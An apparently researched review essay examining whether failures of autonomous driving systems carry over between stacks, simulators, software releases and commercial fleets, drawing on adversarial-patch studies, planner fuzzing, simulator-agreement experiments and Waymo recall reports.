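Patches meant to steer the car off course all failed at first, even though they misled the networks. On a straight road, TCP's network planned a path to the left, towards the oncoming lane, but the car drove straight on. TCP has a rule that compares the planned path with the next point on the GPS route and follows the route if the two differ too much. When the team switched off TCP's rules, the patch took the car out of its lane. NEAT has similar rules, but with them switched off the car still took the bend correctly, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering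 attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of the locations in the simulated town.

These rules check the car's direction. A car that stops is still on its route, which may be why nothing overrode the stops caused by the patches. A rule that checked for unexplained stops might have cancelled those too, but it would also have to let the car stop for real obstacles.

Each patch was made for the stack it was tested on, so the experiment does not show whether a patch that stops TCP would also stop NEAT. Only the method carried over between stacks, and only for stopping the car. The tests covered two locations in one town and used stacks from 2021 and 2022. Still, they show why comparing image networks is not enough to predict whether two cars will fail alike. If two cars had the same network but only one had TCP's route rule, the same patch could mislead both networks and move only one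 car out of its lane.

### Stop signs that the tracker remembered

Security researchers had noticed this gap some years earlier. In *PASS*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 studies of attacks on camera-based detection in automated driving and found that 20 had tested only the component. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) then rebuilt three published attacks that alter stop signs to hide them from the detector, and ran the attacks in simulation on a modular stack with detection, tracking, planning and control. The tests covered 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, at 10 to 30 miles per hour.

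The attacks worked about as well against the detector alone as their inventors had reported. One hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of images taken within 10 metres of it. At 10 miles per hour, each of the other two made the detector miss the sign in 50 consecutive images. But with the whole stack running, those two never made the car cross the stop line illegally, and the first did so only at 10 miles per hour.

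The main reason was the tracker, a program that links detections from one image to the next. The detector had usually recognised the sign from further away, before the altered surface took effect. The tracker kept the sign in memory when the detector later missed it, so the planner continued braking. The tracker deletes an object only after a long enough run of misses, which is more likely on a slow approach. A car covers the last 10 metres in 2.2 seconds at 10 miles per hour but in 0.75 seconds at 30. If the stack processed 20 images a second, it would process about 45 images in that distance at the lower speed and 15 at the higher.

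An attack can therefore fool the detector most of the time and still have little effect on the car. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98 per cent success rate against the detector may not be enough to disrupt tracking. Hu and colleagues found a similar result in a contest where teams covered the side of a truck with a printed patch to try to make a simulated car drive into it. One patch fooled the detector more than 60 per cent of the time, but the car still avoided the truck. A few entries did hide the truck long enough to cause a crash, so tracking makes such attacks harder but not impossible.

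The results also depend on the tracker's settings. A stack that drops objects from tracking sooner would be easier to mislead with the same sign, even if the detector were the same. The low system-level success rates therefore may not apply to other stacks, just as the high detector-level rates may not apply to other detectors.

### Cars on sale

An attacker can use the open code of a research model to calculate which changes to an image will do the most damage, but the software in a car on sale is closed, so an altered sign has to be designed without seeing how the network works. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, printed without access to the workings of the target system, consistently misled a commercial car's perception in real driving. The paper describes this as the first successful physical attack of its kind on a commercial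 classifier.

One success like this proves that a car on sale can be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many other cars would misread the same sign. When researchers later tried published attacks on a wider range of commercial sign-recognition systems, the overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested. One attack that had reportedly worked on a commercial system did not generalise to others.

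One likely reason is spatial memorisation, a design that many commercial systems share. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory for a stretch of road instead of judging each image separately. This resembles the tracker in the stop-sign tests, except that the memory depends on where the car is, so driving slowly would not make the system more likely to drop the sign from memory.

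An attack that works on most single images can still fail against a system that remembers the signs it has recognised. Suppose that the system fails to recognise an altered sign in 95 per cent of images, that the car takes 50 images on its approach, and that each image is an independent chance to recognise the sign. The system would then miss the sign in all 50 images on about 8 per cent of approaches (0.95 to the power of 50). On the other 92 per cent, it would recognise the sign at least once and remember it.

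Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that make the system detect a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fooled the network in 5 per cent of images, the system would register it at least once in 92 per cent of approaches and then store it. Real systems probably differ from both examples. Misreadings tend to cluster at certain distances and angles, so the images are not independent, and a system may wait for several matching images before it stores a sign. Even so, the same memory that protects a car against hidden signs can make it more vulnerable to false ones, so success rates for the two kinds of attack should not be averaged.

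The memory of earlier sign readings also makes failed attacks on commercial cars hard to interpret. Someone outside the company can usually see only what the car displays or does. If an altered sign misleads car A but not car B, B's network may have read the sign correctly, or it may have misread it in nearly every image while the memory kept one correct reading. The attack failed to carry over between the networks only in the first case. In the second, both networks have the weakness, and a software update that changed only B's memory could allow the sign to mislead the car as well.

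## Do faults in one complete driving system appear in another, or in its own next release?

Engineers wrote the memory rule that protects some cars from altered signs, and a modular stack contains many such rules. Outsiders can only guess at the rules in a commercial car, but anyone can read the code of the open stacks Apollo and Autoware, so researchers can check whether two stacks share a faulty rule as well as whether both crash.

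It is easier to show that one test method finds failures in both stacks. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) applied one method to Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. The method calculates situations in which a vehicle must decide whether to go ahead of another, for example at a junction. It uses the vehicle's braking and acceleration limits to ensure that a safe choice always exists. All four autopilots had major defects, and most of the accidents happened because the software overestimated what the vehicle could do when it switched from approaching carefully to crossing. That is a shared failure mode, but the method would have been just as successful on four stacks with unrelated faults.

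### Boxes beside the road

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) came closer to comparing the faults themselves. Its tool, PlanFuzz, looks for planners that stop or give way unnecessarily. It adds objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles to a recorded drive, but only where they should not affect a normal driver. If the planner then gives up a decision, such as driving on or changing lanes, PlanFuzz records a fault. It also measures how close the planner came to stopping the car, for instance by how many centimetres the free width exceeded the minimum, and uses this to choose where to place the objects next.

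The team tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14, an older generation of Autoware. It found nine faults, seven of them in both Apollo versions and two in Autoware. Eight can keep the car from reaching its destination, and the ninth causes an emergency stop.

Apollo and Autoware share a fault in how much space they leave beside obstacles. Apollo 5.0 adds a buffer of 0.4 metres to each object and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 metres. In a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres, with a box just outside each edge, it calculates a free width of 2.7 − 2 × 0.4, or 1.9 metres, so the car stops permanently in front of an empty lane. Autoware's code is quite different but has a similar rule, with a buffer of 1.2 metres. In simulation, its car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers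 also drove a real car by hand between a box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5-metre lane. When they ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data, it decided to stop in every frame.

Although Apollo and Autoware share a rule, they don't fail in all the same scenarios. Apollo stops if the gap between the boxes is less than 2.91 metres (2.11 + 2 × 0.4), while Autoware stops at gaps of up to 4.35 metres. Any pair of boxes that stops Apollo should therefore also stop Autoware, but Apollo would drive through many of the gaps that stop Autoware. Whether a failure found in one system appears in the other thus depends on which system the tester starts with, as with programs 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

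Another of the faults has been found only in Apollo. At a four-way stop, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits until they have left. It counts anything within five metres of a lane's centre as being in that lane, although even a motorway lane is typically only 3.6 metres wide. A bicycle parked beside the road can therefore get onto the list and keep the car stopped permanently, because the bicycle never leaves. Two bicycles are enough to defeat the time limits meant to end the wait. Wan and colleagues report no such fault in Autoware, but their search could not rule one out.

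Apollo 7.0 has a stop-sign fault that is more clearly specific to its own design. Kim and colleagues explain that Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the program for stop-sign scenes can remove the wall. If the car recalculates its route after its front has crossed the line, the planner switches to ordinary lane following, so the wall stays and the car is stuck. A system that doesn't use such walls cannot get stuck in this way.

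Wan and colleagues attribute eight of their nine faults to overly cautious settings or rules, and one to a probable coding error. Such caution may explain why two teams made a similar mistake in different code. A crash is far worse for a developer than a needless stop, so both teams had a reason to choose wide safety margins. But nine faults are too few to show how often this leads different teams to similar mistakes.

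### The same search on a second stack

The search tool scenoRITA was built for Apollo. Li (2024) rebuilt it for Autoware in *Transferring A Testing Technique Among Autonomous Driving Systems*. The tool generates traffic with 5 to 15 other road users, runs the driving system in it, and checks for collisions, unsafe lane changes, speeding, hard braking and fast acceleration. On Autoware, 5,410 scenarios produced 138 violations, or 63 after the tool removed duplicates.

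Unsafe lane changes accounted for 82 of the 138, and hard braking for 51. The rest were four collisions and one case of speeding, with no cases of fast acceleration. Li describes the pattern in Apollo as similar, with unsafe lane changes and hard braking the most common, but gives no Apollo figures.

The similarity is weak evidence that the two stacks share faults. The mix of violations on Autoware varied from run to run. On one map all ten violations were hard braking, while in a run on another all ten were unsafe lane changes. A single run supplied 66 of the 138 violations. The traffic also differed between the stacks, because the Apollo version of the tool can put pedestrians in any lane, while the Autoware version puts them only in lanes they are allowed to use. Hard braking also has many possible causes, so two stacks that both brake hard may not share a fault.

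In one of the collisions, Autoware's vehicle was turning right at a junction when it hit a car travelling straight on at 3.65 metres per second. The scenario did not set the traffic lights, so both vehicles proceeded as if they had a green light. Autoware's prediction software correctly predicted where the other car might go, but the planner did not react because the car was in a lane that should give way, and the planner's rule is not to check such lanes. Li thinks Apollo would probably have handled the situation, but did not test this.

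### Moving a scenario from one stack to another

Testing it would have meant moving the scenario to Apollo, which is difficult because Apollo and Autoware use different files. Apollo's simulator replays Apollo recordings on Apollo maps. Autoware's simulator needs another scenario format and another type of map, in which the same lane has a different number. The LGSVL simulator, which its maker abandoned in 2022, runs only older versions of both stacks. CARLA offers common formats but needs connecting software, and *Transferring Test Scenarios Between Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hong, 2024) reports that this software is not yet mature enough to run scenarios reliably.

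Hong wrote the ADS Scenario Transformer, which converts Apollo scenarios into Autoware scenarios. It reads the position of every road user and the colour of every traffic light from the Apollo recording, converts the positions to global coordinates and finds the same points on Autoware's map. At a junction, one point can lie in several overlapping lanes, so the tool picks the lane that fits a drivable route from the road user's first position to its last. It keeps about one point every five seconds and adds the moments when the road user began to speed up or slow down. It passes on only the route for the ego vehicle, since Autoware has to do the driving.

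Hong moved 13 scenarios from Apollo 9.0 to Autoware 1.0 and compared the runs by eye. Apollo gave way to road users it expected to enter its path, whereas Autoware kept going until they were directly in front of it. Autoware also accelerated more slowly. In one scenario it took about 15 seconds to change lanes, compared with ten for Apollo, and so failed to overtake a stationary vehicle. Autoware was more cautious at pedestrian crossings. It stopped whenever somebody was on the crossing, even at a green light, while Apollo drove on if it could do so safely for the pedestrian.

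Given these habits, each stack probably has failures that the other lacks. The scenarios came from scenoRITA and another tool that searches for violations, but Hong does not report how many of the original violations recurred. A count would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the conversion altered some of the scenarios. In one original, a car turning left stopped across the ego vehicle's path, but in the converted version it stopped further on and left the path clear. Some pedestrians who had been walking also stood still after the conversion. Autoware may therefore get through such a scenario without having faced the original danger.

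Some failures depend on the map. Kim and colleagues report that Apollo 7.0 could not reach its destination lane because its map placed the centres of two neighbouring lanes 3.88 metres apart, eight centimetres more than Apollo's lane-change rule allowed. A slight change to the map could remove such a failure even in Apollo.

### A hostile car against two stacks

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues tested Autoware and openpilot, an open driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, in the CARLA simulator. Their tool, ACERO, controls a hostile car that obeys traffic rules and avoids crashing, but tries to make the car driven by the tested system crash or leave its lane. ACERO succeeded in 219 of 2,000 runs against openpilot and 122 of 5,000 against Autoware.

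Openpilot and Autoware had different tasks, so these rates do not show that openpilot is the weaker system. Openpilot had to stay in its lane and follow another car, while Autoware had to keep out of restricted areas and react to obstacles, cut-ins, oncoming vehicles and pedestrians. Song and colleagues saw no single manoeuvre that made both systems crash, but this is little evidence about transfer because the search tailored each attack to one system and its task.

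The team sorted the successful attacks into 28 groups and traced their causes by hand.

| Cause | Groups for openpilot | Groups for Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's view was blocked | 7 | 6 |
| Perception error | 6 | 4 |
| Planning error | 0 | 5 |

Song and colleagues conclude that failures in the two stacks had similar root causes, but the categories are very broad. "Perception error" covers mistaking one object for another, losing track of an object and wrongly predicting its path. An engineer would repair each of these differently. In one of Autoware's cases, the software predicted a path for the hostile car, then transferred that path to a stationary police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would turn right, and drove into it.

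The evidence is better for one of Autoware's planning errors. A setting that defaulted to zero made the planner skip the step that slows the car for an obstacle. When the team changed the value to three and repeated the attack, the car no longer crashed. The cause is a specific line in Autoware's code, so there is no reason to expect the same error in openpilot.

### Does a failure survive an update?

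A new release can behave like a different stack, even if it shares most of its code with the previous one. To measure how many failures persist, a tester would run the new release on scenarios in which the old one fails repeatedly and count how many it also fails. Nobody seems to have published such a count for Apollo or Autoware.

The best available evidence comes from Wan and colleagues. All seven faults they found in Apollo were present in versions 3.0 and 5.0, although the planner's design had changed considerably in between, so a fault can survive a redesign. The team also confirmed the faults in version 6.0, which made only minor changes to that part of the planner. But the developers had no report to act on, because the faults were previously unknown, so the result does not show how often a fault survives an attempt to repair it.

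Other studies compare releases in ways that leave the question open. *LawBreaker* (2022) ran new searches on two versions of Apollo and found 77 scenarios that could cause accidents with 5.0 and 96 with 6.0. If the accidents are independent, a difference of 19 could easily be chance. Even identical totals could come from different faults. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities in the two stacks' code usually persisted for more than six months, but it examined the security of the code, not how the cars drove.

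Real updates are also hard to study. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) examines which tests developers should repeat after a change. It used artificial faults planted in Apollo 5.0 because most of the project's actual changes affected several modules at once. When a failure disappears after such an update, it is hard to tell which change removed it. This is even harder with a learned planner, since retraining can alter every weight in the network.

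Rerunning the old scenarios can give the wrong answer. Suppose a new version of Apollo reduced the side buffer from 0.4 to 0.3 metres. The car would then stop at gaps below 2.71 metres instead of 2.91. An old scenario with a gap of 2.8 metres would pass, and the tester might record the fault as repaired, although two boxes at the edges of a 2.7-metre lane would still stop the car. Conversely, Apollo 5.0 can get stuck at a stop sign because of parked bicycles, and Apollo 7.0 because of its imaginary wall, so a tester who recorded only that the car was stuck would mistake two faults for one that had persisted.

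*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure of Autoware into a family of related tests. The program first describes the failure's apparent cause, for example that an object partly blocks the route and the planner does not slow down in time. A language model then suggests variations in the weather, the route or the position of other road users. The researchers ran these tests and checked by hand whether the same thing went wrong. Compared with a language model that was not given the description of the cause, the method raised the share of tests that clearly kept the cause by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). Running such a family of tests on the old and new releases would help show whether an update had removed a fault or only changed the conditions that trigger it.

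Researchers often use software that is several releases out of date. Hong was already using Apollo 9.0 in 2024, but a 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues tested version 7.0. The 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper still relies mainly on a 2021 version of LGSVL. Stacks that share a name can differ even more than releases do. Wan and colleagues found the roadside-box fault in Autoware.AI, whereas Li tested its successor, Autoware Universe. Without a new test, nobody can assume that Autoware Universe also stops for boxes beside an empty lane.

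## How much of a reported failure belongs to the simulator?

When Hong moved scenarios from Apollo to Autoware, each stack ran in its own simulator. If Autoware passes a scenario that Apollo failed, Autoware may drive better, or its simulated car may have better brakes. A failure that does not carry over may therefore have come from the simulator. A simulator can also hide a weakness that two stacks share.

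### Where two simulators differ

Some simulators move the car by simple geometry, while others calculate the forces on its tyres and body. In the cut-in from the earlier sections, a competent driver could avoid a collision at any gap above 3.4 metres if the brakes worked instantly. If a simulator adds a brake delay of 0.3 seconds, the gap shrinks by another 1.2 metres before the car slows, and the limit rises to 4.6 metres. The same stack would then avoid a collision at a gap of four metres in one simulator and crash in the other.

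Simulators also render the world differently, which matters for any model that drives from camera images. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) wanted to test TCP, one of the stacks in Wong and colleagues' patch experiments. The existing version, trained in CARLA, failed consistently in three other simulators, so they had to retrain it. The different images are a likely cause, although the car also handled differently in those simulators.

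Timing is a less visible difference. The programs in a modular stack exchange messages with each other and with the simulator, and the messages' arrival times vary. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but that its input varies from run to run. In one scenario, Apollo turned left from a lane meant for driving straight on and hit a waiting car, but in 16 of 20 runs of that scenario it stopped behind the car. Real cars have message delays too, so such a crash may well be possible on the road, but its frequency on a test computer is a poor guide to its frequency in a car.

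Other road users can also cause failures if they replay a recording and do not react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes for the cut-in at four metres per second squared, and a recorded car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed. The recorded car does not slow down and hits the ego vehicle after 2.2 seconds, whereas a human driver would probably have braked. A stack that brakes gently could avoid this collision, so a tester might mistake the collision for a weakness specific to stacks that brake hard.

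### Identical runs with different results

The same driving system can produce different results when it repeats a scenario in the same simulator. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran an end-to-end model ten times in each of 220 CARLA scenarios. The results varied in 96 of them, or 43.6 per cent. This counts any change in the number of offences of any kind, such as two collisions instead of one, so the share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may be lower. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least stable results. In some runs of one cut-in scenario, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle before changing lanes, which caused a severe crash. In another run, the other car changed lanes while still behind, and the ego vehicle had a lighter collision and finished its route.

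To find the source of the variation, the team looked for the first moment when two runs differed. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the sensor data differed within the first three observations, so the variation began in the simulator, not the driving model. The team suspects that tiny rounding differences in the positions of other vehicles grow during the run.

Apollo's collisions were more repeatable. Huai and colleagues collected 658 scenarios in which Apollo had collided, using the simple simulator that comes with it, and ran each scenario nine more times. In each round, 86 to 91 per cent of the collisions recurred, and 72 per cent recurred in all nine. If every collision had the same 88 per cent chance of recurring in each round, only about a third would recur every time. Most of the collisions are therefore highly repeatable, while a minority recur much less often.

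According to *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, the makers of some commercial simulators, such as rFpro, claim that their products are fully deterministic. Determinism makes debugging easier, but a repeatable crash is not necessarily realistic. If tiny changes in the traffic decide whether a stack crashes, a deterministic simulator shows only one of the two results, however often the same test is repeated.

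### Failures that survive a change of simulator

Rerunning a scenario in the same simulator removes chance failures but not those caused by the simulator's brakes or images. Sorokin and colleagues therefore reran failures in different simulators. They tested three lane-keeping models, DAVE-2 (a small image network), ViT (which uses a newer type of network) and the retrained TCP, in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A search changed the shape of an empty road until the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. They then drove a sample of these roads five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

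When the search used one simulator, as most published searches do, an average of 47 per cent of the failures were valid. More than half of those reported by such a search may therefore depend on the simulator. The team's method, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators during the search and prefers roads on which they agree. Of the failures it found, 70 per cent were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results.

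The gap between 47 and 70 per cent is partly due to a difference in the checks. Failures from a single simulator had to recur in ten further runs, five in each of two simulators, whereas MultiSim's had to recur in five. A failure that occurs in 90 per cent of runs in every simulator would pass the five-run check 59 per cent of the time and the ten-run check 35 per cent. Some of the rejected failures may therefore be intermittent faults in the model. But MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators, and three in ten still did not pass the check in the third.

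These averages combine very different results for each model. When MultiSim used BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of DAVE-2's failures and 98 per cent of ViT's were valid, but only about a quarter of TCP's. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figure was 80 per cent for TCP and 55 per cent for DAVE-2. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey differ mainly in their physics, that BeamNG and Udacity differ mainly in their images, and that the models differ in their sensitivity to each. They did not test this, and Udacity and Donkey use the same type of physics, so the explanation is doubtful. Even so, given these figures, no single correction for the simulator effect would suit all three models.

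### When simulators agree for the wrong reason

Simulators can also agree because they leave out the same things. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. All three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunshine, and all three models were trained on drives recorded in those simulators. Agreement among the simulators cannot show how a model would drive in low sun or on a wet road. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs likewise failed on some of the same inputs.

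Requiring the simulators to agree can also discard real failures. If only one simulator models how tyres lose their grip, only that simulator will show the car skidding, and the rule will reject the skid as an artefact. Sorokin and colleagues make no assumption about which simulator is the most realistic, so their method cannot make an exception for the skid. They call a failure valid if it doesn't depend on which of the three simulators is used. That is useful evidence, but weaker than confirming the failure on a road.

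### Cheap simulators and detailed ones

The alternative is to treat the more detailed simulator as the reference. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) did this for two stacks that also run on real research vehicles. Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, had to handle a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in. Its simpler simulator gives the stack the exact positions of obstacles and moves the car by simple geometry, while CARLA, the detailed one, simulates the lidar and the forces on the car. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a motorway, with CommonRoad as the simpler simulator and BeamNG as the detailed one.

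The team ran each of 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. According to its figures, the detailed simulator confirmed only 6.5 per cent of the failures found in the simple one for Autoware Mini, and 9.3 per cent for FrenetiX. Both percentages are uncertain, because only about ten scenarios failed in both simulators and the published figures contradict each other. The paper reports that the simulators agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, but the confirmation figures imply the reverse, so the labels are probably swapped. The confirmation figures also imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures, whereas the text states the opposite. If the team mixed up these two kinds of error, the confirmed shares would be 11.3 and 25.4 per cent. On any of these readings, at least about three quarters of the failures in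 the simple simulators did not recur in the detailed ones.

Missed failures were a serious problem in the cut-in scenario. Six searches in Autoware Mini's lightweight simulator, with about 612 tests each, produced no failure that CARLA confirmed. Searches in CARLA itself found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests, or about 40%.

SimFusion is a program that learns to predict when two simulators will agree, and uses the more detailed one for scenarios where it does not predict agreement. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. The failures were confirmed in CARLA or BeamNG, which are also simulators.

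### A small car on a real track

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulation with reality using a small model car on an indoor track. They built a virtual copy of the car and the track in a modified version of Donkey, one of the three simulators in the ensemble. They tested two driving stacks, an end-to-end model that steers from camera images and a modular stack that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. A run failed if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle.

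The end-to-end model was trained to drive in one room. When the team moved it to another room with a different floor, track and background, it completed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones, on average after 37 per cent of the track. The simulator copied the floor and lane markings, but probably not the unfamiliar surroundings that caused the model to fail.

Back in the original room, the team put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. This time the end-to-end model failed all five simulated runs but completed all five real ones. The modular stack completed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight on the real track.

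The team then replaced one part of the simulation at a time. The real car drove on the real floor while the end-to-end model received simulated images that matched the car's position. The model again failed all five runs, so the simulated images were enough to cause the failures, even with real handling. When the model received real camera images with only the obstacles drawn in, it completed all five runs. For the modular stack, the team bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The stack then completed all eight real runs, so the fault was in perception, and the simulated sensor had made the obstacles too easy to detect.

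The simulated car's handling was also wrong. Its turning radius on left turns was about one metre, compared with 1.8 metres for the real car. But correcting the handling alone did not fix the end-to-end model's failures, which suggests that improving only a simulator's physics may leave the main source of false failures in place. This test used a small car in a quiet room, though, and physics may matter much more for a full-sized car at high speed on a motorway.

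### One stack in each simulator

The obstacles on the bend show how comparing two stacks that ran in different environments can go wrong. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| | Simulation | Real track |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular stack | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The end-to-end model failed only in simulation, and the modular stack failed only on the real track. If one laboratory had tested the end-to-end model in simulation and another had tested the modular stack on the real track, both would have seen failures and might have reported a shared weakness. Had they swapped environments, neither would have seen a failure, and the scenario would have seemed harmless. The counts are small, particularly for the modular stack, which failed four times. If the environment made no difference to that stack, all four failures would still fall on the real track about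 one time in 26.

The same problem arises when two stacks are tested in different simulators. Suppose stack A fails 30 per cent of scenarios in simulator 1, and stack B fails 10 per cent of the same scenarios in simulator 2. Perhaps A is worse and would also fail 30 per cent in simulator 2. Or perhaps the stacks are equally good and simulator 1 is harsher, so both would fail 30 per cent there and 10 per cent in simulator 2. The two results fit both explanations, and testing more scenarios in the same two combinations would not help. The tester also needs to run A in simulator 2 and B in simulator 1.

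With all four results, the tester can compare the stacks within each simulator. If A fails 20 percentage points more often than B in both simulators, the difference comes from the stacks. If both stacks fail 20 points more often in simulator 1, it comes from the simulators. If the gap between the stacks differs between simulators, there is an interaction, and a single figure for the difference between A and B would be misleading. On the small track, the gap reversed between simulation and reality: the end-to-end model's failure rate was 100 points above the modular stack's in simulation and 50 points below it in reality.

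The transfer ratio subtracts each stack's baseline failure rate, which fully corrects for simulator 1's effect only if that effect is the same in every scenario, such as five added percentage points. If the simulator's weak brakes matter only when a car cuts in closely, they add failures to the hard scenarios but not to the baseline, so the subtraction doesn't remove them.

Published studies often lack some combinations of stack and simulator because the stacks do not run in both simulators. Osikowicz and colleagues found that only three of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results in another simulator, MetaDrive, but they had to use a different driving model there and so do not compare the two simulators. In SimFusion, each stack had its own pair of simulators, traffic situations and definition of failure, so the difference between 6.5 and 9.3 per cent does not show whether Autoware Mini or FrenetiX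 is more sensitive to the choice of simulator.

A tester who cannot run A in simulator 2 might use a third stack, C, that runs in both. If C's failure rate is 20 percentage points higher in simulator 1, the tester could subtract 20 points from A's failure rate there before comparing it with B's in simulator 2. This works only if changing simulators affects A and C equally. The lane-keeping results give little reason to expect that, since the same pair of simulators produced almost entirely valid failures for DAVE-2 and ViT but mostly invalid ones for TCP.

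## Do commercial fleets fail in the same ways on public roads?

Results from public roads are free of simulator distortion, but nobody can rerun the same scenario with a different driving system. Comparisons between companies therefore depend on which situations their cars happened to meet and what people reported. Four kinds of failure have left a public record: passing stopped school buses, entering closed lanes, misreading police and emergency scenes, and driving into floodwater. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest driverless fleet in the United States, has recalled cars over all four. A few well-known cases show whether other companies' cars fail in the same ways as Waymo's, but rarely whether the causes are the same.

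### One fault in every car

Every car in a fleet runs the same software, except during the days or weeks when a new release is rolling out, so a software fault in one car is normally present in all of them. In Phoenix on December 11, 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out across a turning lane and a traffic lane, and the tow truck kept going after the first collision. Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck faced in different directions. It updated the software and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

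Both cars ran the same program, so after the first hit the pickup, the second was likely to hit it too if it approached in a similar way. The second crash was good evidence that the fault was repeatable, but almost no evidence about whether another company's car would have hit the pickup.

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal report of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and for a driverless fleet the remedy is usually a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Because of this incident, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and reported that all of them had the defect.

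The car had detected the water, so the failure was its decision to continue. A competitor's car might have made the same decision even with better sensors, though a stricter rule might have stopped it. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. This prevents further incidents but does not repair the planner, so a year with no flooded cars would not show that the fault was gone.

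### The school buses

The school-bus investigation also began with one car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm. On October 17, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The agency had a report of only this incident, but it considered earlier incidents very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

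Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also submitted by Waymo, the company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release of August 20, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopping for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a tester who had cleared the previous version would have had no failing scenario to rerun on the new one.

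Waymo installed a corrected version on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 10, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 traffic citations, all between September 25 and November 14.

Education Week (2026) reports that the incidents continued after the recall, and by late January the Austin school district in Texas had documented 23 of them. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of one by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a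 question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

As in the previous autumn's failure, the car stopped correctly and then left too early. But the immediate cause this time was a person's wrong answer, and software that no longer tries to avoid blocking the bus can still act on that answer. The software may have contributed, because the car sent the question to a person only after failing to settle it itself. In its request for information from Waymo, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", so its count of incidents can cover both human and software failures. Anyone judging whether another company's system shares the fault needs to separate the two, because that company could run the same planner and avoid the January incident by training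 its assistants better.

Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the stopped bus. Four passed it before the Waymo moved, so they weren't copying it. This suggests that the situation is hard for drivers in general, or at least that many of them ignore the rule, but Waymo's software fault can't explain why these drivers passed.

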